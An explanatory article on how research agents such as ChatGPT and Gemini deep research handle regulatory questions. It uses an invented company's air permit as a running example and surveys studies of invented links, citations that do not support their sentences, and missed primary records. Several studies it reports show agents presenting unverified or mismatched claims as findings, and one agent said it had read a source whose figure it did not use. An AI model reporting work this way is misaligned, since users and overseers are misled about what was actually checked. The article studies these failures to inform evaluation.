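# How reliable AI research agents are on regulatory and factual questions, and why they report unverified claims as findings

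## How a research agent turns a question into a report

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs its own web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Vendors usually sell this as "deep research". The agent is built on a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and can search the web and open pages many times before it answers. *DRACO* (2026), a set of test tasks that staff at the search company Perplexity built from users' requests, defines deep research as breaking up a complex query, searching repeatedly for varied sources and combining the evidence into a structured, cited report.

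Research agents share much of their machinery with so-called AI scientists, which are systems that propose hypotheses, run experiments in code and draft papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems. An AI scientist tries to produce a new result, while a research agent reports what other people have already put on record. A single document settles many of the questions people give a research agent, such as whether a company held a permit on a given day or what a statute required last year.

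### The products

Google launched Gemini Deep Research in late 2024, and OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT in February 2025, using an early version of its o3 model. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), that model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards outputs a grader scores well. A run took 5 to 30 minutes, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls*, which covered the feature's move to a newer model. That update, which Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026) dates to 10 February 2026, also let users limit a search to websites they chose.

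In April 2026 Google replaced its earlier research agent for developers with two, one quick and one more exhaustive. The same infrastructure serves the Gemini app, NotebookLM, Google Search and Google Finance (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*), so people can receive an agent's research without looking for a research agent.

By late 2026, vendors were also adding research to agents that do a wider range of work. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which researches a subject and produces finished documents, in July, and "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computer, in September, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Perplexity offers a similar product, Teammates, and lists legal research among its sample jobs, according to Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*. TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs.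 Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) found that all four services still had a dedicated research mode in October.

### The loop, step by step

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. Commercial agents have more tools but follow much the same cycle. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scholarship, finds that designs are converging on one sequence of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Most of these steps lose some of the information they receive, and the losses accumulate.

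The agent begins by splitting the question into parts. At this point it has only the user's words, any files the user attached and whatever the model absorbed in training. The agent in *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research inside companies, can either write a detailed plan, with areas to investigate, expected sources and criteria for success, or list a few smaller questions. OpenAI and Google both let the user edit the plan before the run starts, which makes it easy to catch the problem early if the plan leaves out the official record.

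Next the agent writes search queries. Each query returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short excerpt that the search engine picks. The system in *DeepPlanner* (2025) receives ten results per query. The agent uses this information to choose which pages to open. It cannot choose a page that ranked eleventh, or one that the search engine never indexed, unless a later query or a link leads there.

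When a research agent opens a page, it may see only a summary. The simplest browsing tools return the full text, but a language model can take in only so much text at once, and a long page leaves less room for everything else, so many designs shorten pages first. DeepPlanner's browsing tool starts with the opening segment of a document, summarises what is relevant to the query and returns the collected summaries instead of the page. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent designs, describes a system called WebThinker in which a second language model summarises each page according to the agent's reason for clicking on it. Summaries save space but can omit details the agent needs later. If an agent opens a ninety-page permit to find the emission limits, for example, the summary will probably give the limits but may well leave out the date of issue, which the agent might need for a later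 step.

The agent keeps notes as it works. DRBench's agent stores processed material in a database that it can search by similarity of meaning, looks for gaps and runs further searches to fill them. It then queries the database when writing the report. If a note left out a qualification, such as "according to the applicant" or "as of March", the agent can recover it only by going back to the page.

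*AI for Auto-Research* describes agents as continuing until they can write the report "with sufficient confidence", as judged by the system itself. Yu and colleagues list premature stopping among the common errors: the agent answers before it has gathered the evidence that the task requires. Nothing in the loop signals that the decisive document is still missing, so an agent that has read twelve pages that agree with one another can treat its research as complete.

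The agent then writes the report, a step that Yu and colleagues express as *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where *r* is the report, *q* the question, *D* the pool of documents that the agent has fetched, and *f* the language model. The formula simplifies the practice, because the model also draws on knowledge from its training and can fill a gap in *D* with something plausible. The reader receives the report but sees little of the trajectory, which is the full sequence of plans, searches, pages and notes that led to it. However, OpenAI promises users a list of sources and an activity history with every completed report in *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

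### Why regulatory questions are a hard test

Many research questions don't depend on any single source. A report on the merits of heat pumps, for example, can draw on fifty pages and would change little if one were missing. But the answer to a regulatory question often depends on one primary document, the record that settles the question, such as a filing, permit, statute, court order or original dataset. News stories, blogs and statistics aggregators are secondary sources, which report what a primary document contains. There may be dozens of them, and they can all be wrong at once even though they rank well in search engines.

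The primary document is usually in a register, a public body's official collection of records, which people usually search through its own form. The results page often does not exist until somebody fills in the form, so a general search engine may have nothing to index. Several errors in Yu and colleagues' catalogue closely match this situation: the agent searches the general web when it needs a specialised source, the page requires interaction the agent cannot perform, or the site blocks automated visitors. Their agents for finding specific facts had only two tools and ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the catalogue is more useful for identifying possible errors than for estimating how often they occur now.

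Security rules can also keep an agent from reaching records. According to OpenAI's system card, the 2025 agent could not construct arbitrary web addresses or navigate to them, because a malicious page might otherwise trick it into leaking private data inside an address. This rule would also shut the agent out of any register whose records have addresses built from search terms. Some of these barriers no longer apply. Since August 2026, the ChatGPT Work browser has been able to work on some websites that require a login, and OpenAI's examples of its use include filling in official forms.

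An agent that can fill in a form still has to know which form to look for and what to type into it. Agencies file a permit under the name of the legal entity that applied, which may share no words with the name used in the news. Applications, drafts, final permits and amendments each have their own date, so an agent asked who held which permit before 1 June has to choose the right date. In the United States, a state agency, a local agency or the federal Environmental Protection Agency may issue an air permit. If the agent searches the wrong agency's register, it gets an empty list, which it could mistake for proof that no permit exists.

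Haas and Tadepalli write that Google's April 2026 agents weigh conflicting evidence and draw on authoritative sources such as company filings with the US securities regulator, but the improvement they report over the previous version comes from an internal comparison. In a small outside test, Mikah Sargent, the host of a TWiT programme, asked four services about rebates and tax credits for a heat pump in Sacramento and compared the answers with official data. ChatGPT's ordinary web search got the key facts right in two and a half minutes. Its deep research mode took four minutes, cited fewer sources and got the tax credit wrong. Perplexity cited 17 sources, all official, and was accurate. Gemini cited 40, mostly blogs and vendors, and needed heavy correction. One question isn't enough to rank the products, and TWiT marks its write-up as AI-generated and human-reviewed, but the test does show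 that a longer search can produce a less accurate answer than a short one.

### An invented example

Northfield Power is an invented company that runs gas turbines. A user asks a research agent whether Northfield held an air permit for its turbines before 1 June 2026. (An air permit is a licence to emit pollutants within set limits.)

The state environmental agency issued the turbines' air permit on 14 April 2026 to Larkspur Generation LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary of Northfield, and filed it in the state register under Larkspur's name. Local residents searched the register for "Northfield", found nothing and posted on social media that the turbines had no permit. Two reporters repeated the claim. A web search for "Northfield" and "air permit" now returns the posts and the news stories, but not the permit.

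An agent can complete the whole loop without a malfunction and still answer "no". The snippets, the pages behind them, and the notes all agree.

### Four properties of a statement

A finding is a statement that a report presents as established by the research. Readers tend to assume four things about it.

- It is true.
- The cited page supports it, which means that the page contains what the sentence attributes to it.
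- The agent checked it, which means that during the run the agent compared it with a source able to establish it.
- Its wording is as confident as the evidence allows, and no more.

A statement that lacks the third property is an unverified claim, even if it is true. A statement can have any one of the four properties without the other three, as four sentences from imaginary reports on Northfield show.

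| Sentence in the report | How it came about | Only property that holds |
|---|---|---|
| "Northfield certainly had a permit by June." | The agent guessed, and linked to a story about turbine noise. | True |
| "Northfield had no air permit." | The agent copied the sentence from the news story that it cites. | Supported by its citation |
| "The state issued the permit on 14 August 2026." | The agent opened the permit, misread a blurred "April", and linked to Northfield's home page. | Checked by the agent |
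| "Northfield may have had no permit, but this rests on unconfirmed posts." | The agent saw only snippets, and its link leads to a deleted post. | Stated with fitting confidence |

Benchmark designers already separate some of these. DRACO grades each report on about 39 criteria, of which roughly 20 concern factual accuracy and 5 concern citations to primary documents. *QUEST* (2026), which presents a family of research agents and a method for training them, tests fact seeking and citation grounding as different abilities. Checking is harder to grade because the evidence for it is in the trajectory, not the report. Yu and colleagues point out that a right answer need not come from valid reasoning. Similarly, Ding and colleagues say that the techniques AI scientists inherit from general-purpose agents (search, memory and self-critique) improve exploration but do not guarantee that anyone has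 independently checked a claim. Of the 24 working systems in their sample, 83% had public code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

An agent can also be confident and wrong. OpenAI tested its 2025 agent for social bias using a mix of clear questions and ambiguous ones, for which the correct answer is "unknown". The agent answered 95% of the clear questions correctly and 63% of the ambiguous ones. The test did not involve permits, and the model is old, but this kind of gap matters when a record is missing.

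For regulatory work, the case in the second row of the table is probably the most dangerous, because a careful reader who clicks the link will find the exact sentence the report cites and become more convinced of something false.

### What a good answer looks like

A good answer to the Northfield question might run as follows.

> Yes, the state agency issued an air permit for the turbines on 14 April 2026. The holder is Larkspur Generation LLC, which Northfield's annual filing lists as a wholly owned subsidiary. Two news stories report that Northfield had no permit. The register has no entry under "Northfield", which may explain those reports. It shows no change to the permit between 14 April and 1 June.

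The answer needs two primary documents, since the permit alone does not connect Larkspur to Northfield. The agent must also have read the permit closely enough to know that it covers these turbines and not other equipment on the site. The answer includes the conflicting news stories because a user who has already seen them would otherwise wonder whether the agent had. The agent wrote "may explain them" because that explanation is a guess.

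Sometimes the agent cannot open the state register. It can still usefully report that, according to news stories, there was no permit, that it could not search the register, and that the question remains open until someone searches there under the names of Northfield and its subsidiaries. A plain "no" on the same evidence would be over-closure, a denial based on a search too incomplete to justify it.

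## Citations: whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim

A reader can check three things about a citation: whether the link leads to a real page, whether that page is about the subject of the sentence, and whether it contains what the sentence claims. A citation supports the sentence only if it passes all three checks, and the first two are much easier to pass than the third. Search engines return working addresses and rank pages by how closely they match the query, so an agent that copies an address from its results will usually cite a real page on roughly the right subject. But the search can't check whether the page supports the agent's sentence, because the agent hasn't written it yet.

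Suppose a report on Northfield Power says that the state issued an air permit for the company's turbines on 14 April 2026. If the citation links to a profile of Northfield's chief executive, the page exists but is about the wrong subject. A news story about the permit dispute is about the right subject but may not give the date. The permit itself gives the date. Even when the cited page exists, covers the right subject and states the claim, the claim can still be false because the page is wrong.

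### Invented links and dead links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026) measured how often cited links fail. They used existing answers to DeepResearch Bench, a public set of 100 research queries in Chinese and English. The answers came from two research agents (OpenAI's, and Google's running on Gemini 2.5 Pro) and eight language models with ordinary web search. All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025, and their answers contained about 23,000 links in total.

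A program requested each address and counted it as "non-resolving" if the request returned an error or got no reply. The researchers did not count error 403, which means the site refused the request, because publishers often use it to block automated traffic. For each failed address, the program looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed, so the researchers classed the link as "stale". Otherwise they classed it as "hallucinated", meaning the model had probably invented it.

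Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once worked, which suggests that the agent found them in a slightly outdated search index. Four of OpenAI's search models gave no dead links that had once worked, so all their dead links were apparently invented, although each model supplied only 300 to 400 links.

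The archive test is less reliable for official records. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but the test would count a real page as invented if the archive had never saved it. The archive is less likely to have pages that sit behind a register's search form, so a dead link to a genuine permit could look invented.

Research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for plain search models, but the agents' figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search invented 4.8%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than any of the four OpenAI search models, which ranged from 5.4% to 8.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may allow its agent to cite only pages it has visited, but they could not see inside the product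 to check.

Google's agent gave 113 links per query and OpenAI's gave 41, but more links did not mean better ones. A second experiment tested three search models on 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini gave about 11 links per question, of which 4.2% failed, while GPT-5.1 gave about 46, of which 8.5% failed. Failure rates also varied by subject. Claude's was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

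Dead links are at least easy to fix. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line program that classifies a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They let the same three models use it on 435 of the questions and replace the links that failed. The share of links in the final answers that were confirmed broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were not live.

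Those results leave out the 10% to 20% of links classed as "unknown", mostly because sites blocked the program. When the researchers opened 600 unknown links from the earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, up to about 2% of links in the corrected answers would be dead without a warning. More importantly, urlhealth tests only whether a page exists. An agent can replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the sentence, and the experiment did not measure how often that happened.

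### Working links that do not support the sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC applied all three tests to the same reports. They ran 14 language models in their own research agent, so the results describe the models in that agent, not products such as ChatGPT's deep research. The newest of these models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out in early 2026.

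First, an ordinary program splits each report into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. The system then tries to fetch every cited page. Finally, a language model checks whether each page is on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
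|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but scores for whether the sources supported the claims ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4 had the best links but was among the weaker models on support. Newer models were not reliably better, as GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5. The three openly available models often failed to produce a report with citations.

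Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", which makes the result sound worse than it is. The judge gives a zero when the page contradicts the sentence, but also when the page doesn't mention the fact or leaves it uncertain, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that half the sentences are false. The way the program pairs sentences with citations may lower the scores further. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. Many writers do cite this way, but a sentence that the agent meant as its own comment would count as a failure.

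The test may also be smaller than it appears. The paper gives a total of 130 queries, but success rates such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 attempts and fit 30 exactly. If each model answered only about 30 queries, small differences between models mean little. But the gap between how often links work and how often they support the claim is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

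### Whether longer research weakens citations

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching improves citations. They ran the agent with two models and raised its limit on tool calls (single actions such as a web search) from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
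| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarises this as a fall of about 42%, which is the average, in percentage points, of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant, so a reader who only clicked the links and glanced at the pages would miss the decline.

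Onweller and colleagues think the cause is information overload, because a model that collects more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A run with two tool calls can produce only general statements, which are easy to support, while a longer run will find more figures and dates that the agent can get wrong. The high starting scores may also be unreliable because the short runs probably contained few citations, though the paper doesn't give the counts.

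GPT-5.4's result in the depth test is also hard to reconcile with its result in the main test. In the main test, the models from the three large companies made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. In the depth test, with limits of 70 to 150 calls, it scored between 17% and 37%. Something other than the number of calls must have affected the scores, perhaps the choice of queries.

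The number of supported facts can also grow while the percentage of good citations falls. Suppose a short run produces 10 citations, 8 of which support their claims, and a long run produces 100, 50 of which do. The score drops from 80% to 50%, but the reader gets 42 more good citations, along with 48 more bad ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether anyone will check the citations.

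The score also doesn't measure whether the agent found the right answer. In the Northfield case, an agent could find a mistaken news story and cite it perfectly with two tool calls, but it would need many more to find the permit.

By contrast, *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study from the technology company ByteDance, found that research agents' citations were better supported than those of the language models underneath them. The researchers asked for literature surveys on 100 academic topics and collected the agents' reports between 14 and 25 July 2025. For OpenAI's agent, 78.9% of the statements with citations matched their sources, compared with 31.4% for o3, the model that powered it, when o3 had search tools and a limit of five tool calls. Google's agent scored 72.9%, compared with 59.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same limit. The companies had probably also trained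 their agents to write reports, so the extra searching may not explain the gains. But the results show that long research and well-supported citations can go together, so the length of a run is not a reliable sign of how careful its citations are.

### Measuring a whole report

Checking each citation separately misses statements that have no citation. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, instead compares every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists. The software splits the answer into statements and marks the relevant ones, leaving out filler such as "That's a great question!". It then downloads the sources and builds two matrices with a row for each statement and a column for each source.

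In the citation matrix, *C*, the cell *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 if statement *i* in the answer cites source *j*, and 0 otherwise. In the factual support matrix, *S*, the cell *S*ᵢⱼ is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*, whether or not the statement cites it. A language model, GPT-5 by default, fills in the support matrix.

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a source supporting the statement:

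> citation accuracy = Σ(*C*ᵢⱼ × *S*ᵢⱼ) ÷ Σ*C*ᵢⱼ

The product *C*ᵢⱼ × *S*ᵢⱼ is 1 only when the statement cites the source and the source supports it, so the fraction is the share of all citations in which the source supports the statement.

The unsupported-statement rate is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports:

> unsupported-statement rate = (relevant statements *i* with *S*ᵢⱼ = 0 for every *j*) ÷ (all relevant statements)

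For example, a hypothetical report on Northfield has 10 relevant statements and 12 citations. Nine of the citations support the statements they are attached to, so citation accuracy is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. Two of the statements have no support in any listed source, so the unsupported-statement rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

Citation accuracy and the unsupported-statement rate can change independently, so readers can learn little about a report from a single score. If the agent deletes the three bad citations, citation accuracy rises to 100%, but the two unsupported statements remain and the unsupported-statement rate stays at 20%. If the agent instead adds the permit to its list of sources, and the permit supports one of those two statements, the unsupported-statement rate falls to 10% even if no sentence cites the permit.

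Neither formula measures truth, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say they did not assess whether answers were right. A source may also support a claim even if the agent didn't use it. Rao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations were added afterwards to statements the model had written from memory.

### Results from August 2025

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited several products, using the versions publicly available on 27 August 2025. They asked 303 questions. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed 135, and the other 168 were loaded questions on debated topics, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

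| System in August 2025 | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Research agents and extended modes** | | |
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com ARI | 62.9% | 39.3% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| **Ordinary AI search** | | |
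| Bing Chat | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| You.com | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |

GPT-5 deep research did far better than the other agents on unsupported statements and had the highest citation accuracy. Its answers were also the longest in the audit, at about 142 statements each, compared with 30 for Perplexity's agent. According to Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 tended to make narrow statements and cite sources that directly supported them, while Perplexity relied heavily on the first pages it found and spread its citations across loosely related sources.

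Whether deep research supported its statements better than search depended on the product. Switching from search to deep research cut the share of unsupported statements from 58.9% to 12.5% with GPT-5, but raised it from 31.6% to 97.5% with Perplexity. You.com and Microsoft's Copilot also did worse in their longer modes.

Some of the figures need confirmation. The paper's table gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3%, but its text says 40.3%. The shares of relevant statements and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100% for GPT-5 deep research (87.5% and 12.5%), GPT-5 web search and You.com's ARI, although the two measures are defined differently and there is no reason they should. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its agent averaged about six citations per answer and more than half of them were accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. Errors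 in the table could explain these patterns.

ReportBench lends some support to DeepTRACE's result for GPT-5. It gave OpenAI's agent 78.9%, very close to DeepTRACE's 79.1%, even though it used different questions, a different judge and an earlier version of the agent. Neither test covers the models these companies have released since, so the ranking of products is now mainly of historical interest.

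### What the errors look like

Li and colleagues divide the failures they found into two types. One is *citation hallucination*, in which the reference is made up. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search tools rather than running as Google's research agent, described a system for counting bus passengers and linked to a paper on ResearchGate, a site where academics share their work. The address looked ordinary, but clicking the link would have shown that the page did not exist.

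In a *statement hallucination*, the source exists but the sentence citing it does not match it. OpenAI's agent credited a method of training models to "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" and linked to a real paper that describes the method, but Kulkarni was not one of its authors. A researcher of that name had published a different paper on a similar subject, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned of it in training and merged the two. Similarly, a regulatory report might link to a genuine permit but name the wrong company as its holder. A reader who checked the report's emission limits against the permit would find them correct and might never check the name.

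Medical specialists have looked for such errors by hand. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reviews this work, including tests that some of its own authors ran. The most detailed results come from Keplinger and colleagues, who asked five research agents from 2025 to write a review of dermatology literature. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent led to an identifiable publication, and about 70% were correct in every detail. However, more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle error or misrepresentation of the source. For the agents from Google and Perplexity, 47% to 50% of references had fake authors or titles.

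Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, tested OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's agents in February 2025 and the general agent Manus in March. They asked each agent to review research on using the eye to detect diseases elsewhere in the body, a field in which they are experts. Wong and colleagues report that the errors included trials that never took place and incorrect statements about regulatory approvals, and that these looked harmless to non-experts. A reader could check an approval against an official record, but would do so only if the sentence gave them a reason to.

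Agents don't always make citation errors. Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's agent for recent evidence on predicting how patients respond to immunotherapy. They compared every citation with the original publication and found no errors. They present this as a single successful case and warn against expecting the same quality elsewhere.

A language model can also get a reference partly right. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five people graded 2,736 references on orthopaedic treatment from the chatbot, not the research agent. About 7% were invented, but only 49% were correct in every detail. The most common error was a wrong identification number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. A wrong permit number would cause similar trouble, because a reader who searched the register for it would find nothing or somebody else's permit.

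### How far to trust automated judges

DeepTRACE needed about 80,000 decisions on whether a source supports a statement, far too many to pay people to make. All the large tests of citation support described here therefore use language models as judges, so their results depend on how often the models judge correctly.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had two people repeat 100 of the judge's decisions. The correlation between the people's decisions and the judge's was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. If half the statements had support and the judge marked statements as supported as often as the people did, they would have agreed 81% of the time. The researchers call the correlation moderate and do not assume the judge's decisions are correct.

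Errors at that rate can change a score considerably. Suppose a judge is wrong about 19% of good citations and 19% of bad ones. An agent whose citations are 90% good would receive a score of

> 0.90 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.19 ≈ 0.75

or 75%. An agent whose citations are 50% good would still score 50%. The judge puts the two agents in the right order but makes the better one look much worse than it is. If a judge has different error rates for different writing styles, it could get the order wrong as well.

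The other studies give less information about their judges. Onweller and colleagues reviewed between 50 and 100 decisions by hand to adjust their judge but do not report how often it agreed with them. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as their judge and kept the passages it relied on so that outsiders could check why a citation failed.

The studies also treat inaccessible pages differently. Onweller and colleagues count a page behind a paywall as a broken link. Rao and colleagues leave out pages that return error 403, since nearly all of those they opened in a browser belonged to working sites. DeepTRACE could not download about 15% of its sources and excluded them from the calculations that needed their text. A citation to an official site that blocks automated visitors could therefore count against an agent in one test and be left out of another, even if the agent had cited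 the right record.

People disagree about citations too. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of medical chatbots, two reviewers sorted 157 citations into categories such as "verifiable" and "fabricated". They initially agreed on 80.9% of them and settled the rest by checking the references again. They weren't judging whether the sources supported the claims, but their disagreements show that one person's verdict is not a perfect standard.

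Automated judges may be too lenient about small errors. Li and colleagues' judge found a mismatch in about 21% of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent in July 2025. The dermatologists found at least one subtle inaccuracy in more than 50% of the cited statements from an OpenAI agent from the same year. The subjects differed, and the human reviewers may have applied a stricter standard. But a judge that looks for a passage resembling the sentence could easily accept a sentence that names the right permit but gives the wrong date, even when the question is whether a company had the permit before 1 June.

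## Missing the primary document

A report can cite real pages accurately and still give the wrong answer because the agent never used the primary document. For the Northfield question, that document is the air permit the state issued to Larkspur Generation. An agent can miss it in four ways.

- The search never finds it. The agent looks for "Northfield air permit" on the web and gets only news stories.
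- The agent sees it but does not open it. The permit appears ninth in the results under Larkspur's name, and the agent opens only the first three pages.
- The agent opens it but cannot read the relevant part. The permit is a scan, and the agent's software cannot make out the date of issue.
- The agent reads it but uses another source. The date is in the agent's notes, but the report repeats the news stories.

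The reader gets the same wrong answer in each case, but the fixes differ. If the search tool covered the state register, the permit would appear in the results, but an agent that ignores what it has read would still answer incorrectly.

### Early failures

FutureSearch, a start-up that sells AI-assisted research, asked OpenAI's research agent questions that the start-up could already answer. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025), published about two weeks after the agent's release, describes six of the agent's mistakes.

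| Question | Agent's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by an AI agent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 17.5% | 34.5% |
| Excess deaths per million people in the UK by the end of 2023 | 2,730 | 3,473 |
| Original source of a widely cited forecast of cybercrime costs | Statista | Cybersecurity Ventures |
| World market for alternative meat in 2023 | $7.2 billion | $6.4 billion |
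| Check Point Software's products and the cyber attacks they relate to | 34 products | 45 products |
| OpenAI's current projects | Mixed confirmed projects with speculation | Included several announced projects that the agent missed |

FutureSearch calls these failures "strange" and seems to have picked them for that reason, so they show what kinds of errors occurred but not how often.

The agent's estimate of excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years) was 21% too low. The agent extrapolated from old data and then looked for confirmation in weaker sources, including Reddit, although Our World in Data publishes a full dataset containing the answer. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the agent missed a newer model's result and gave an older number that appeared in several sources.

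In two cases the agent had found the right document. In one, it had the original cybercrime forecast, a PDF from Cybersecurity Ventures, but credited the forecast to Statista, which republishes other organisations' statistics. In the other, it said it had read the market estimate by the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to meat, but it gave a higher figure from a less credible page. FutureSearch says the agent failed to extract the right number. The agent may have been unable to read the number, or it may have read it and preferred the other one. Its claim to have read the report doesn't show which happened, because a browsing tool may pass on only a summary.

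In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked a number in a sample report that OpenAI had put on the agent's product page. The report gave iPhones 69% of the Japanese smartphone market and cited Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter measures web traffic, not ownership, and had not shown 69% for at least a year. Statista's data came from the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, which put iPhones at 36%. A Japanese regulator's survey of phones in use put iPhones at about 47%.

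The report therefore contained two separate errors. Its number did not match its sources, and those sources were not the best available. If the agent had copied Kantar's figure correctly, its citation would have passed every test, but its answer would still have been 11 points off the regulator's. Evans adds that the question was vague, since "adoption" can mean sales, phones in use, share of usage or spending on apps.

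*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Jon Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test that FutureSearch ran after its six cases. (The DeepResearch Bench that supplied the queries for the study of dead links is a different benchmark.) FutureSearch's 89 tasks include finding a reliable number, tracing a claim to its source and compiling a dataset. Skilled people worked out the answers, and the researchers stored copies of the relevant web pages so that later models would have the same evidence.

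An agent running on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024, scored 0.27 out of 1 on the live web, and one running on o3, from April 2025, scored 0.51. Some tasks are ambiguous and some marking is wrong, so the researchers guess that even a perfect agent would score only about 0.8. On that assumption, agents closed

> (0.51 − 0.27) ÷ (0.80 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

of the gap to a capable person with plenty of time in one year. After reading the agents' trajectories, Bosse and colleagues thought that this slightly overstated the progress.

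### When the search never finds the document

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents fail to find official pages. It tested ten language models with a search tool on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. The answer to each question was on one of 576 government web pages. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.3% correctly. On a sample of 150 questions, Gemini scored 77.3%, while five volunteers with ordinary search engines and unlimited time averaged 92.7%.

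To find out why a model failed, the researchers gave it the right page and asked the question again with search turned off. If the answer was still wrong, the model had misinterpreted the page. If it was right, they checked the log of the original attempt to see whether the model had searched and whether the search had returned the page.

| What happened in the original attempt | Share of wrong answers, averaged over ten models |
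|---|---|
| The model did not search | 34.5% |
| The model searched, but did not retrieve the official page | 37.6% |
| The model retrieved the page but answered wrongly, or misunderstood the page even when given it | 27.9% |

Research agents always search, so the top row mostly concerns chatbots that decide whether to search. DeepSeek V3.2 is closer to a research agent, since it searched for at least 99% of the questions. The official page was missing in just under half of its failures. But every model in the test used the same search provider and could retrieve at most ten pages per question. A research agent that opens fifty pages might find more of the official ones.

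Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones. Liu, Zhong and colleagues suspect that local sources are scarcer in the models' training data. The drop matters for permits because state and local agencies often issue them.

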